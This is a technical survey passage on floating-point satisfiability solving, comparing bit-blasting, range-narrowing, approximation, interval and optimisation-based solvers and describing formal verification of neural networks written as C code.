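A SAT solver usually takes its formula as a list of clauses. A clause is an "or" of variables and negated variables, and all the clauses must hold together. To translate a circuit, the SMT solver introduces a variable for the output of each gate, or small group of gates, and adds clauses that tie it to the inputs. If R means "round up", four clauses express the rounding rule:

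- not R, or G
- not R, or T, or L
- R, or not G, or not T
- R, or not G, or not L

The first two allow rounding up only when the rule permits it, and the other two force it when the rule requires it.

Short programs can produce millions of clauses in this way. Zeljić, Wintersteiger and Rümmer (2016), in *An Approximation Framework for Solvers and Decision Procedures*, give counts for a simple controller that runs in a loop. In each step it reads an input and performs three additions or subtractions and two multiplications by constants, all in float64. The query is whether the output can leave the range from −3 to 3 when every input is between 18 and 22. Z3 produced the following:

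| Steps | Clauses | Variables | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96,000 | 12,000 | 1 s |
| 10 | 1.3 million | 161,000 | 27 s |
| 20 | 2.6 million | 326,000 | 288 s |
| 50 | 6.6 million | 822,000 | 3,297 s |
| 100 | 13.3 million | 1.6 million | over an hour |

Each further step adds about 134,000 clauses. Going from 10 steps to 20 doubles the size of the formula but increases the solving time tenfold. Z3 took almost an hour at 50 steps, even though the property already fails at the third step and many different inputs violate it. Zeljić and colleagues point out that finding a violation requires neither very large numbers nor many digits, yet the translation includes the circuitry for both.

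### Searching bit by bit

The SAT solver uses conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). It guesses the value of a variable, then uses the clauses to infer the values of others. Whenever all but one part of a clause is false, the remaining part must be true. If this leads to a contradiction, the solver works out which guesses caused it, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and backtracks. The added clause remains valid for the rest of the search.

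A simplified run on the neuron's query, "y ≤ x fails", could go as follows. Let S be the last bit of the rounded sum s. For x between 0 and 1, s is 4 if S is 0 and 5 if S is 1.

1. The solver guesses S = 0. Then s = 4, t = 0 and y = 0, so y ≤ x holds, which the query forbids. The solver adds the clause "S".
2. It guesses L = 1, which means that the sum already ends in 1 before rounding. Only x = 1 does this. Then y = 1, so y ≤ x holds again, and the solver adds the clause "not L".
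3. With S = 1 and L = 0, rounding must have changed the last bit, so R = 1. The clauses for R then force G = 1 and T = 1. The inputs that fit are 0.625, 0.75 and 0.875, and the solver returns one of them.

An actual run takes more and smaller steps, because the solver must work through many gates to reach each conclusion about s, t and y. It never derives a statement such as "x + 4 rounds to 5 if x is above 0.5". Its clauses concern individual bits, which makes inequalities between numbers awkward to express. For a non-negative x, x ≤ 0.5 takes four clauses over the bits of x in the 6-bit format and 25 in float32. Simplex represents the same inequality as a single bound.

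Facts that are obvious about numbers can require long proofs about bits. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026) considers whether a + b and b + a can ever differ. A solver that knows addition is commutative can answer at once. After bit-blasting, however, the formula contains two copies of the adder with the inputs swapped, and the proof has to compare them wire by wire. It shows that both copies select the same larger exponent, then produce the same shifted significand, then the same sum and carry at each position. The paper shows that such a chain of small equalities exists for positive normal numbers, and this kind of structure lets a SAT solver find a short proof. There is no obvious chain of this kind between two different orders of a long sum, because their intermediate results don't match.

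Solvers recover some of the lost structure by simplifying the formula before they translate it, for instance by replacing b + a with a + b. But rounding invalidates many of the most useful rules, such as cancelling the 4s in the neuron.

The number of possible inputs is a poor predictor of how hard a circuit is to check. *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (2026) reports checking a float32 adder against SMT-LIB's `fp.add` for all 2^64 pairs of inputs. Bit-blasting succeeded because the adder handles only about 56 bits at a time and contains no multiplier. The multiplications checked this way were in bfloat16, whose significands give 64 partial-product bits, compared with 576 for float32.

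### CBMC, Z3 and SymFPU

Chip designers want circuits that are fast and use little power, while a SAT solver benefits from a formula in which one known bit quickly determines others, so a circuit that works well in hardware may not suit a solver. Brain and colleagues designed SymFPU, a library of circuits that developers can build into solvers, with this difference in mind.

CBMC packs every result into the standard format and unpacks it again for the next operation. The translation can't skip the packing step, because that step also erases leftover bits when the result is a special value. SymFPU uses an unpacked form that corresponds one-to-one with the packed numbers, so it can skip packing and unpacking between operations. In the neuron, the sum s can go straight from the adder to the subtractor. SymFPU also shifts subnormal numbers when it unpacks them, so that every nonzero significand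 starts with a 1. The position of the leading 1 is then mostly known in advance, and the circuit can omit a large normalising step that CBMC performs before rounding. Z3 has its own circuits, which normalise only when an operation needs it.

In 2019, Brain, Schanda and Sun compared CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, with eight other solvers or configurations on eleven collections of problems, with a limit of one minute for most problems. With SymFPU built in, CVC4 solved the most problems in nine of the collections. One exception was a set of 214 problems chosen to be hard for bit-blasting. Among the bit-blasting solvers, SONOLAR solved 67.8% of these, CVC4 61.2%, MathSAT 59.3% and Z3 33.2%. A version of MathSAT that searches over intervals did best, with 69.2%. SONOLAR was therefore only 1.4 percentage points behind a solver that uses a different method, but 34.6 points ahead of Z3, which uses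 the same one. Brain and colleagues concluded that the quality of an implementation can matter more than the choice of technique.

These circuits are easy to get wrong, and an error in one can make a solver return UNSAT for a query that has a counterexample. While testing SymFPU, its developers found hundreds of bugs in existing solvers, which had caused tens of thousands of wrong answers. They also relied on tests rather than proof to argue that SymFPU is correct. *Decision Procedures Work Status May 21 2025* (2025) describes Fp.lean, a project to build floating-point bit-blasting in the proof assistant Lean, where such a proof is possible.

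### The ESBMC comparison of 2020

A software verifier can also do the translation itself and pass only bit vectors to the solver. Gadelha, Cordeiro and Nicole (2020), in *An Efficient Floating-Point Bit-Blasting API for Verifying C Programs*, added such a translation to ESBMC, a verifier that began as an offshoot of CBMC. They tested it on the 466 floating-point programs of that year's software verification competition, with 15 minutes per program. "Native" in the following table means that ESBMC left the floating-point operations to the solver:

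| Solver | Correct results, native | Correct results, ESBMC's translation |
|---|---|---|
| Boolector | not supported | 421 |
| MathSAT | 414 | 329 |
| Z3 | 390 | 387 |

None of the runs gave a wrong result.

Z3's two scores are close because its native procedure is bit-blasting and ESBMC's translation is modelled on it. The native formulas had only 1% to 2% fewer variables and clauses. The scores show that ESBMC reproduced Z3's translation well, but they don't compare bit-blasting with an alternative. The choice of solver mattered much more, since Boolector solved 92 more programs than MathSAT with the same translation.

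Boolector's lead of seven programs over native MathSAT is hard to interpret because the two runs differ in both the translation and the solver. The programs also contain loops and arrays, which affect the solvers differently.

MathSAT solved 85 fewer programs when ESBMC translated the floating-point operations than when MathSAT handled them natively. Gadelha and colleagues report that these programs contain chains of multiplications, and they blame the loss of word-level structure in translation. They suspect that MathSAT's native run used its interval-based method, but couldn't check because the source code is closed. In the 2019 comparison, that method was a separate option, and MathSAT's default was bit-blasting. If the native run also used the default, both runs relied on bit-blasting, but the native one started with more information about the formula.

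*ESBMC* (2026), a later survey of the verifier, states that solvers' native floating-point support reliably beats ESBMC's own translation, and that ESBMC now uses it by default with solvers that offer it, including Bitwuzla. Since Bitwuzla also translates to bits, this result favours leaving the translation to the solver, not avoiding translation.

### Bitwuzla

Bitwuzla, the successor of Boolector, uses SymFPU, as does cvc5. It won the floating-point division of the 2025 SMT competition. According to SMT-COMP's *FPArith (Single Query Track)* (2025), it solved 1,751 of 1,849 problems within 20 minutes each, and cvc5 solved 1,697. Bitwuzla solved 52 more satisfiable problems than cvc5 but only two more unsatisfiable ones. In the logic QF_BVFP, both solved all 527 problems, but Bitwuzla took a total of 558 seconds of processor time and cvc5 took 3,214, according to SMT-COMP's *qf bvfp single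 query* (2025). Because both solvers use the same library of circuits, these differences probably come from the simplification before the translation and the SAT solving after it.

Wide multiplications remain a problem. Niemetz, one of Bitwuzla's developers, notes that they can overwhelm a SAT solver at as few as 32 bits, and multiplying two float32 significands gives a 48-bit product. Bitwuzla can therefore leave the result of an integer multiplication unconstrained at first, add general facts about multiplication when a proposed solution violates them, and build the full circuit only as a last resort.

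A solver with high competition scores may still be unable to handle long sums. *Deciding Scale Placement in MXFP4 Dot Products with Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports solver times for queries about dot products, the kind of sum a neuron computes, with 4-bit elements and float32 operations. Bitwuzla took 14 seconds of processor time for two terms, 499 seconds for four and more than 19 hours for eight. Z3 took 21 minutes for two terms, and cvc5 reached the one-hour limit. Each neuron in the layer described above has 64 terms, although its constant weights make the products simpler.

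## Floating-point solvers that use ranges, approximations or search

Bit-blasting builds a full circuit for every operation, even if the answer depends on only a few of that operation's bits. Other solvers try to avoid this work. Some track a range of possible values for each variable. Others solve an easier formula and repair the answer, replace rounded results with intervals of real numbers, or search numerically for a solution. Their developers have tested them mostly on formulas from the verification of ordinary programs.

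### Narrowing ranges

A floating-point constraint solver narrows ranges as Tsao and Talbot's solver JET does, but its rules follow floating-point arithmetic, so it keeps the neuron's three counterexamples. Given s = 5 and s = x + 4, it keeps every x for which the sum rounds to 5, which in the 6-bit format is every value from 0.625 to 1.25. The solver FPCS introduced such rules, and the solvers Colibri and ObjCP-FP adopted them.

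Like JET, these solvers narrow the ranges until nothing changes, discard a part of the search if a range is empty, and otherwise split a range. JET leaves very small parts undecided, but these solvers keep splitting until every variable has only one value left, and then return SAT.

Narrowing never removes a solution, so the formula is UNSAT if the solver discards every part. A floating-point format has finitely many values, so the splitting must end. These solvers are therefore decision procedures, although they may take far too long.

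On the 6-bit neuron, narrowing alone finds all the counterexamples to "y is at most x". The range of x is 0 to 1 at the start:

| Constraint | What the solver learns |
|---|---|
| s = x + 4, rounded | s is between 4 and 5 |
| t = s − 4, rounded | t is between 0 and 1 |
| y = ReLU(t) | y is between 0 and 1 |
| y > x | y is at least 0.0625, and x is at most 0.875 |
| y = ReLU(t), backwards | t is at least 0.0625 |
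| t = s − 4, backwards | s is 5, so t and y are 1 |
| s = x + 4, backwards | x is at least 0.625 |

The range of x now contains only 0.625, 0.75 and 0.875.

Ranges work less well when a variable occurs more than once. For example, x − x is 0 for every finite x, but if x is between 0 and 1, subtracting the ranges gives −1 to 1, because they don't record that both operands are the same number. Splitting the range of x helps only gradually. For x between 0 and 0.5, the computed range is −0.5 to 0.5, and it shrinks to exactly 0 only when x has a single value left.

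A solver can sometimes restore the link by rewriting the formula. Program verifiers tend to break a calculation into single operations, with a new variable for each result. Zitoun and colleagues designed ObjCP-FP to rebuild the original expressions first and merge repeated parts. In (x + y) × (x + y), for instance, a naive translation gives the two factors separate variables. If each is between −1 and 1, so is their product. After merging, the solver has one variable multiplied by itself, and a special rule for squares gives a range from 0 to 1. In one test problem, the rewriting reduced the number of variables from 152 to 82. Colibri instead strengthens the narrowing with "distance constraints".

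The way a solver splits ranges also matters. Solvers for real numbers usually cut a range in half, but Collavizza, Michel and Rueher (*Searching critical values for floating-point programs*, 2015) found a five-way split more reliable with FPCS. This split tries the smallest, middle and largest values individually, and then the two ranges between them. They tested it on small programs, including one that computes a triangle's area from its sides with Heron's formula. The square of the area can't be negative over the reals, but FPCS found sides of about 5.517, 4.711 and 0.807 for which float32 gives roughly −0.00001. The five-way split took 0.7 seconds, while halving found nothing in three minutes. The software verifier CBMC, which uses bit-blasting, took 0.28 seconds on the same query.

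FPCS can also prove that no such input exists. For a rewritten version of the triangle program, it proved in 30 seconds that the squared area never exceeds its real maximum by more than 0.00001. CBMC did not finish within three minutes. Halving was faster than the five-way split this time and took 9 seconds.

ObjCP-FP uses a variant of the five-way split that picks 0, 1 or −1 as the middle value if the range contains one of them. It gives priority to variables whose ranges contain many floating-point values relative to their width. After splitting a variable, it must split others for a while, because repeatedly splitting the same range helps less each time.

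Zitoun and colleagues compared it with six other solvers or configurations on the Griggio suite, the 214 problems hard for bit-blasting that Brain, Schanda and Sun had also used. Each problem had a limit of one minute:

| Solver | Satisfiable, of 117 | Unsatisfiable, of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| ObjCP-FP | 116 | 86 |
| Colibri | 96 | 70 |
| MathSAT, range-based | 75 | 72 |
| SONOLAR | 82 | 59 |
| CVC4 | 77 | 51 |
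| MathSAT, bit-blasting | 69 | 53 |
| Z3 | 34 | 20 |

Range narrowing alone doesn't explain ObjCP-FP's total of 202. Its 2017 version, which used the same narrowing rules, solved 148. That version solved 180 when the search was forced to change variables, 170 when repeated expressions were merged, and 201 with both changes. The test suite also favours range-based solvers. Zitoun and colleagues conclude that SAT-based solvers are better on problems with little numerical calculation.

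### Learning from ranges

A plain constraint solver does not record why a part of the search failed, so it may repeat the same work elsewhere. The range-based version of MathSAT adds the learning that makes SAT solvers effective. The method is called abstract conflict-driven clause learning (ACDCL), where "abstract" refers to the ranges that stand in for sets of individual values. Haller, Griggio, Brain and Kroening presented it for floating-point logic in 2012 and, with D'Silva, published a longer account in 2014.

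ACDCL works like a SAT solver, except that it guesses a bound on a variable instead of the value of a bit, and it draws conclusions by narrowing ranges. When a range becomes empty, the solver has reached a contradiction, and it learns a clause that forbids a combination of bounds.

Suppose the solver starts on the 6-bit neuron by guessing that x is at most 0.5. Narrowing gives s = 4, t = 0 and y = 0, so y can't exceed x. The solver learns the clause "x > 0.5". In a larger formula, the contradiction might also depend on another input z being at least 2. The clause would then be "x > 0.5 or z < 2", and it would apply throughout the search.

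Learning doesn't restore the link between the two occurrences of x in x − x. Like the other range-based solvers, ACDCL must split ranges to be complete. MathSAT splits them by taking the variables in turn and cutting each range into two parts with equally many values.

Benchmark results suggest that ACDCL tends to solve a problem quickly or not at all. In *Exploring Approximations for Floating-Point Arithmetic using UppSAT*, Zeljić, Backeman and colleagues (2017) ran it on 130 satisfiable problems with a limit of an hour each. ACDCL was the fastest of eight configurations on 65 of them and solved 68 within ten seconds, but it solved only 86 in total, while MathSAT's own bit-blasting solved 99.

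On the Griggio suite, it was also the only solver to answer a larger share of the unsatisfiable problems than of the satisfiable ones, which helps in proving that properties hold.

### Solving an easier formula first

Many formulas have solutions that don't depend on the last digits of float32 or float64. A solver can look for these in a smaller format, where the circuits are smaller too. UppSAT, the framework of Zeljić and colleagues, does this around an existing solver, its "back end":

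1. Translate the formula into a smaller format, starting with the 6-bit format used for the neuron.
2. Ask the back end for a solution.
3. If it finds one, transfer the values to the original format, recalculate the results there, and return SAT if the original formula holds.
4. If the recalculated values fail, increase the precision of the operations that caused the largest errors.
5. If the small formula has no solution, increase the precision everywhere.

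There are six levels of precision, and the last is the original format. At that level, the back end solves the original formula, so UppSAT always terminates with a correct answer if the back end does.

The recalculation in step 3 can repair small errors. Zeljić and colleagues use the formula

y = x + 1.75, y ≥ 0, and (x = 2 or x = −4).

In the 6-bit format, 2 + 1.75 rounds to 4, so the solver finds x = 2 and y = 4. These values don't satisfy the formula in float32, where the sum is exactly 3.75. But if UppSAT keeps only x = 2 and recalculates y, it gets 3.75 and has a correct solution without a second round of solving.

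The repair fails when the solution exists only because of rounding in the small format. For example, when the query is about a float32 version of the neuron y = ReLU((x + 4) − 4), the solver finds the counterexamples 0.625, 0.75 and 0.875 in the 6-bit format. But float32 can store x + 4 exactly for all three, so the recalculated y equals x and UppSAT must continue with a larger format. Approximation therefore helps least with violations that come from rounding.

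An UNSAT answer at low precision isn't conclusive because the original format has more values and different rounding. For an unsatisfiable formula, UppSAT has to go through the smaller formats and then solve the full problem anyway. Zeljić and colleagues tested only satisfiable problems for this reason. These are their results for three back ends, where the times include only solved problems:

| Back end | Alone | With smaller formats |
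|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 97 solved in 34,526 s | 101 solved in 14,992 s |
| MathSAT, bit-blasting | 99 solved in 16,748 s | 101 solved in 8,279 s |
| MathSAT, ACDCL | 86 solved in 10,071 s | 78 solved in 8,448 s |

The method roughly halved the time for both bit-blasting solvers, and it needed the full format for at most two of the problems it solved with each back end. It did not help ACDCL overall, probably because the work of narrowing a range depends much less on the number of bits.

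UppSAT can also approximate with real arithmetic. This version ignores rounding, uses Z3 to find a solution in real numbers, rounds that solution to floating-point numbers and checks it. If the check fails, the only possible refinement is to return to the original formula. The approximation succeeded directly on only 20 of the 130 problems. It would not help with the neuron, because "y > x" has no solution in real numbers.

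Ramachandran and Wahl proposed a more elaborate repair method in 2016. If a solution from the easier formula fails, their method keeps the current values of all variables but one and uses a floating-point solver to look for a suitable value for the last. Zeljić and colleagues say this often repairs a failed solution quickly, but they had not added it to UppSAT.

CBMC can use over-approximations, which allow every result of the original operation and possibly others. If the approximate formula is UNSAT, the original is too, as with the triangles that replace ReLUs. CBMC can also use under-approximations, which allow fewer results than the operation itself, so any solution they have also solves the original formula. If neither kind gives a conclusive answer, CBMC has to try a more precise approximation.

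### Translating into real intervals

Ishii, Tomita and Aoki (2021), in *Approximate Translation from Floating-Point to Real-Interval Arithmetic*, apply the same principle with real numbers. Their method replaces every floating-point result with an interval that is certain to contain it, and passes the inequalities between interval bounds to an ordinary solver for real arithmetic. If v is the exact result of an operation and p is the number of significand bits, the interval reaches from

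v − |v|/2^(p − 1) − c to v + |v|/2^(p − 1) + c,

where c is a small constant for subnormal numbers. This allows about twice the error of rounding to nearest, so that it covers every rounding mode. A flag records whether the result could also be NaN, and extra cases deal with overflow. The formula for the bounds is linear apart from the absolute value, so a linear floating-point formula remains a linear real one.

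The method then solves two versions of the formula in parallel. They treat a comparison such as y > x differently:

- The weak version requires only that the upper bound of y is above the lower bound of x. If it is UNSAT, no rounding could make y exceed x, and the original formula is UNSAT as well.
- The strong version requires the lower bound of y to be above the upper bound of x. If it is SAT, y exceeds x whatever the rounding, and the original formula is SAT.

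In any other case, the answer is "unknown". The strong version also requires x to be an interval wide enough to contain a floating-point number, because a solver for real arithmetic might choose x = 0.1, which isn't one.

The float32 neuron with the constant 4 can produce all three outcomes. For the query "y exceeds x by more than 0.001", the weak version is UNSAT because the intervals allow a total error of less than 0.000001. For "y exceeds 0.5", the strong version is SAT, for example with x near 0.9. For "y exceeds x", the weak version is SAT but the strong version is UNSAT, so the method returns "unknown" even though counterexamples exist. Like the error-bound methods for networks, this method works when a property holds or fails by more than the possible rounding error.

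Ishii and colleagues tested it on two collections with a limit of 20 minutes per problem. One consists of linear real-arithmetic problems that they converted to float64, leaving the rounding mode open. The other is the Griggio suite. The table counts only problems to which some solver found the answer, and gives the best result among the three settings of their method:

| Solver | Converted linear problems, of 153 | Griggio suite, of 200 |
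|---|---|---|
| Real intervals | 128 | 94 |
| Z3 | 111 | 132 |
| CVC4 | 82 | 155 |
| Colibri | 69 | 163 |
| MathSAT, range-based | 39 | 158 |

CVC4's floating-point solver ran out of memory in 122 cases on the linear collection, while the real-interval method did so in at most 17. The real-interval method also returned as many as 31 "unknown" answers, depending on the setting.

The weighted sums of a ReLU network are also linear, so the first column is encouraging. However, the problems left the rounding mode open, whereas a network normally uses a single mode. The open modes favored the real-interval method, which covers every mode anyway, while the other solvers had to consider the modes as extra possibilities. Colibri often stopped with an error, apparently for this reason. Ishii and colleagues also found that "unknown" answers become more common as the number of operations grows, and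 even one neuron in an image classifier performs hundreds.

### Searching for a satisfying input

A solver that only looks for counterexamples can treat the formula as an optimisation problem. It turns each condition into a penalty that is 0 when the condition holds and positive otherwise. For a = b, the penalty can be (a − b)², and for a ≤ b it can be max(0, a − b)². The solver adds the penalties of conditions that must all hold, and multiplies those joined by "or", because a product is 0 when any factor is 0. An input with a total penalty of 0 satisfies the formula.

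XSat, goSAT and Grater work this way. JFS instead uses fuzzing, a technique from software testing. It compiles the formula into a program, runs it on many inputs, and mutates the inputs that reach new parts of the program.

If the search fails, the formula may be unsatisfiable, or the search may have got stuck. For example, a search for an x that makes the 6-bit neuron's y larger than x can get stuck if it starts at x = 0.375, where y is 0. Reducing x brings the two closer together, so the search moves to x = 0, where they are equal and the condition still fails. All the solutions are in the other direction, above 0.5. Replacing the rounded operations with real ones doesn't help, because y then equals x everywhere and the penalty gives no direction.

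Some of these solvers can also return wrong SAT answers, as Zeljić and colleagues warn about XSat. *Scalable Floating-Point Satisfiability via Staged Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) describes StageSAT, a solver that reduces this risk by becoming more precise in three stages. It first uses a fast descent to find a promising region, then measures errors in floating-point steps instead of ordinary distances, and finally searches among the neighbouring floating-point numbers.

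GradSAT, the solver from *Accelerating Floating-Point Satisfiability Solving via Gradient Normalization*, replaces the early stages. A few conditions often dominate the total penalty. For example, if a formula contains both a high-degree polynomial and a simple equation, the polynomial's penalty may change so steeply that the search ignores the equation. GradSAT therefore gives every condition a weight and adjusts the weights at each step. It increases the influence of conditions that have made little progress since the start and reduces that of conditions with excessively steep penalties. This part runs on a graphics processor and treats the variables as real numbers.

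GradSAT then passes the best candidate to StageSAT's last stage, which searches nearby values using exact floating-point arithmetic. It returns SAT only after checking the solution under IEEE 754. If the penalty stays above 0, the answer is "unsat-guess", which doesn't prove that the formula is unsatisfiable.

The paper compares ten solvers on 443 problems, with a limit of 20 minutes each. The problems come from five sets: MathSAT-Small (130), MathSAT-Middle (35), MathSAT-Large (49), Grater (118) and JFS (111). MathSAT-Large is the hardest. Only the last four solvers in this table can prove a formula unsatisfiable:

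| Solver | Solutions found, of 26 | Proofs of unsatisfiability, of 23 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSAT | 24 | 0 | 105 s |
| StageSAT | 24 | 0 | 208 s |
| Grater | 16 | 0 | 819 s |
| XSat | 12 | 0 | 134 s |
| goSAT | 8 | 0 | 8 s |
| JFS | 4 | 0 | 1,102 s |
| Bitwuzla | 19 | 20 | 444 s |
| cvc5 | 19 | 17 | 493 s |
| MathSAT | 12 | 14 | 648 s |
| Z3 | 10 | 6 | 911 s |

In the paper's count, GradSAT solved 45 problems and Bitwuzla solved 39, but 21 of GradSAT's answers are guesses. None of the guesses conflicted with an exact solver's answer, but a user doing verification could rely on only the other 24, compared with all 39 of Bitwuzla's.

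GradSAT has an advantage on satisfiable problems, mainly in speed. In the other four sets, it solved all 321 satisfiable problems and Bitwuzla solved 317. On the JFS set, GradSAT took 7 seconds on average and Bitwuzla took 104. The graphics processor accounts for an unknown part of this difference. The published results include no run of GradSAT with fixed weights, so the benefit of the changing weights is hard to separate from that of the processor.

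The three MathSAT sets contain 214 problems and are probably the Griggio suite under another name. Bitwuzla solved 201 of them, and ObjCP-FP solved 202 in 2020. A good bit-blasting solver can therefore now solve most of a suite chosen to be hard for bit-blasting. These results don't show which solver is faster, because Bitwuzla had newer hardware and 20 times as long.

### Running several solvers in parallel

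These methods succeed on different problems, so a user can run several solvers at once as a portfolio and take the first conclusive answer. Researchers often estimate a portfolio's performance by running each solver separately, then choosing the best one for each problem.

Zitoun and colleagues did this for the Griggio suite:

| Portfolio | Satisfiable, of 117 | Unsatisfiable, of 97 |
|---|---|---|
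| Four bit-blasting solvers | 95 | 61 |
| The same four and MathSAT's ACDCL | 96 | 86 |
| Colibri and ObjCP-FP | 117 | 91 |
| All seven | 117 | 92 |

Adding ACDCL to the bit-blasting solvers brought 25 more proofs of unsatisfiability but only one more solution. So, at least for proofs, adding a different method helped more than adding another bit-blasting implementation. The other five solvers together solved only one problem that neither ObjCP-FP nor Colibri solved.

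Approximation mostly saved time. When Zeljić and colleagues added UppSAT's configurations to a portfolio of its back ends, the portfolio solved only two more problems (112 instead of 110), but the total time fell from 25,135 to 12,516 seconds.

These estimates exclude the time needed to start and coordinate the solvers. In a bachelor's thesis, *Understanding SMT Solvers*, Schmidt (2025) ran a portfolio of Z3, cvc5, goSAT and two configurations of Bitwuzla on an eight-core computer, with a limit of one minute per problem. Over six benchmark sets, the portfolio was 1.14 times as fast as Bitwuzla alone and 1.35 times as fast as cvc5.

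All of the portfolio's gain over Bitwuzla came from the Griggio suite, where the total time fell from 4,698 to 565 seconds. Most of that gain was due to goSAT, which took only 775 seconds by itself. But goSAT can't prove unsatisfiability, and nearly half of the suite is unsatisfiable. The portfolio's time probably includes problems on which goSAT stopped early without an answer, so the speedup for conclusive answers may be much smaller. On the other five sets together, the portfolio took 8,127 seconds and Bitwuzla 5,144. The largest of these sets has almost 40,000 very easy problems, on which starting several solvers took more time than it saved.

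## Neural networks checked with exact machine arithmetic

Few of the formulas developers use to test floating-point solvers come from neural networks. Researchers who have verified networks with exact machine arithmetic have mostly started from C code. The code fixes the format of every number and the order of additions in every sum, and software verifiers for C already exist. These verifiers translate the program into a formula and pass it to a SAT or SMT solver.

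For the neuron y = ReLU((x + 4) − 4), a float32 program with the property "y is at most x" could look like this:

```
float x = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();        // any float32 value
__VERIFIER_assume(x >= 0.0f && x <= 1.0f);  // only 0 <= x <= 1
float s = x + 4.0f;
float t = s - 4.0f;
float y = t < 0.0f ? 0.0f : t;              // ReLU
if (!(y <= x)) reach_error();               // the property fails
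```

The verifier must determine whether any input reaches `reach_error`. A bounded model checker, such as CBMC or ESBMC, first unrolls the program's loops up to a chosen number of iterations and gives the result of every assignment its own variable. This produces a list of equations much like the SMT-LIB version of the neuron. CBMC bit-blasts the equations for a SAT solver, as the bachelor's thesis *Exploring The Relationship Between Unwind Bound and Model Checking Complexity in CBMC* describes. ESBMC passes them to an SMT solver.

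These formulas are exact only if the compiler and processor follow the IEEE 754 rounding that the verifier assumes. Manino and colleagues point out that the C99 standard leaves the accuracy of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to the implementation. The verifier can therefore be wrong about the compiled network, for instance if the compiler fuses a multiplication and an addition into one operation.

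CAISAR, a verification platform built on Why3, can translate an ONNX file into an SMT-LIB formula for an ordinary SMT solver, without going through C code. Like any translation from ONNX, this one has to fix an order for the additions.

### Fixed-point networks in ESBMC

*Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (Sena, Song and colleagues, 2021) presents an early system based on C code as a method for both floating-point and fixed-point networks, and *QNNVerifier* (2021) describes a tool for it. However, the main experiments used fixed-point numbers. ESBMC ran with an option that represents C's floating-point types as fixed-point bit vectors, and the solver Yices decided the formulas in QF_AUFBV, a logic with bit vectors, arrays and uninterpreted functions but no floating-point numbers.

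Sena and colleagues show with a two-neuron network why the number format matters. The network computes

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂),

and its output must be at least 2.7 for the input (0.749, 0.498). Over the reals the output is 2.745. With six bits after the binary point, a number has to be a multiple of 1/64. If the conversion rounds down, the inputs become 47/64 and 31/64, and the output is 172/64 = 2.6875, which is too small. If the conversion rounded to the nearest multiple, the inputs would be 0.75 and 0.5, and the output of 2.75 would satisfy the property again.

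The first experiments used two small classifiers, one with 49 weights for iris flowers and one with 310 weights for 5 × 5 images of vowels. ESBMC ran without a time limit on a machine with 128 GB of memory.

Both classifiers use S-shaped activation functions, which Sena and colleagues replaced with lookup tables. If a function's slope never exceeds λ, a table with at least 1 + Lλ/ε evenly spaced entries over an interval of length L is accurate to within ε. The sigmoid has a maximum slope of 0.25, so a table with 1 + 40 × 0.25/0.01 = 1,001 entries is accurate to within 0.01 between −20 and 20.

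The tests used lookup tables with a range from −6 to 6 and steps of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. With steps of 0.01, ESBMC proved 94 of 156 properties and found counterexamples to the other 62. With steps of 0.001, it ran out of memory on four of the 94 and on all 62. Sena and colleagues chose 0.01 and confirmed the counterexamples by running the networks with the original activation functions. They could not confirm the proofs this way, so the proofs apply only to networks that use the lookup tables.

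Frama-C, a tool that analyses C code, calculated a range for every intermediate value in the program being verified. Adding these ranges to the program made some proofs up to a hundred times faster but did not help find counterexamples.

ESBMC also simplified the formulas, partly by regrouping long sums to add the terms in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. Without simplification, it ran out of memory on every property. Regrouping doesn't change the result in the study's fixed-point format, where overflow wraps around, but it can change the result in floating-point arithmetic, so the formula would describe a different program.

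Among the solvers tested, Yices was up to a hundred times faster than Boolector, Bitwuzla was about as fast as Boolector, and Z3 failed to finish most of the queries. So although Bitwuzla later led floating-point competitions, it isn't the fastest solver for every machine-arithmetic formula.

Sena and colleagues then compared ESBMC with Neurify and Marabou, two verifiers for real arithmetic, on one property of the 45 ACAS Xu aircraft networks. ESBMC and Neurify proved the property for all 45, while Marabou timed out on 13. When ESBMC and Neurify each ran on one processor core, ESBMC was faster on 24 networks.

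The comparison is much less favourable to exact arithmetic than it seems. To avoid overflow, Sena and colleagues used 28 of the 32 bits for the sign and the whole-number part. That left four for the fraction, so every weight had to be a multiple of 1/16, and ESBMC was analysing much coarser networks than the other two tools. If the five inputs also lie between 0 and 1, the range to which the study normalises its data, there are only 17⁵ (about 1.4 million) possible combinations, few enough for a computer to try them all.

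The paper states that the method also works for convolutional, recurrent and graph networks. In a dissertation on the same work, *Automated Verification and Refutation of Quantized Neural Networks*, Sena (2021) claims only that it works for feedforward networks, the kind covered by the experiments.

### Checking that two programs agree

Software verifiers can also compare two versions of a network. *CEG4N* (2022) presents a method for quantizing a network without changing its behaviour. An optimiser generates a quantized version, and a C verifier checks whether it is equivalent to the original. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the optimiser uses it when generating the next version. The resulting networks were up to 72% more accurate than those from other quantization techniques.

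The verifier limits how large a network can be checked this way. Manino and colleagues cite the 2024 journal version by Matos and colleagues, in which software verifiers timed out more often than verifiers designed for neural networks. They add that this problem leads practitioners to use real-valued models instead, which are unsound for the quantized network.

Proving that two implementations of even a single operation are equivalent can be too hard for software verifiers. *C2TACO* (2023), by De Souza Magalhães, Woodruff and colleagues, describes a tool that translates C code for operations on matrices and larger arrays into TACO, a more compact language for such operations. The tool generates candidate programs and compares their outputs with those of the original on examples, which takes much less computation than proof. According to Manino and colleagues, the software verifiers in that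 study could not prove two matrix-multiplication algorithms equivalent for arrays larger than 10 × 10 × 10. Floating-point arithmetic adds a further obstacle, because two algorithms that add numbers in different orders are usually not exactly equivalent.

### The problems in NeuroCodeBench

These studies used different networks, properties and tools, so their results are hard to compare. *NeuroCodeBench* (2023) introduced a common collection of networks in plain C and found that software verifiers could not give correct verdicts on most of its properties. In version 2.0, Manino and colleagues expanded the collection to 912 programs, 305 of them new, and they updated some of their results in June 2026.

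The programs range from single mathematical functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters, all in float32. Each contains one property, and whether it holds is known in advance. For functions with a single input, Manino and colleagues established this by trying every float32 value. The layers have 2 to 10 values, and their properties follow from their definitions. For example, a linear layer whose weights form the identity matrix must return its input unchanged.

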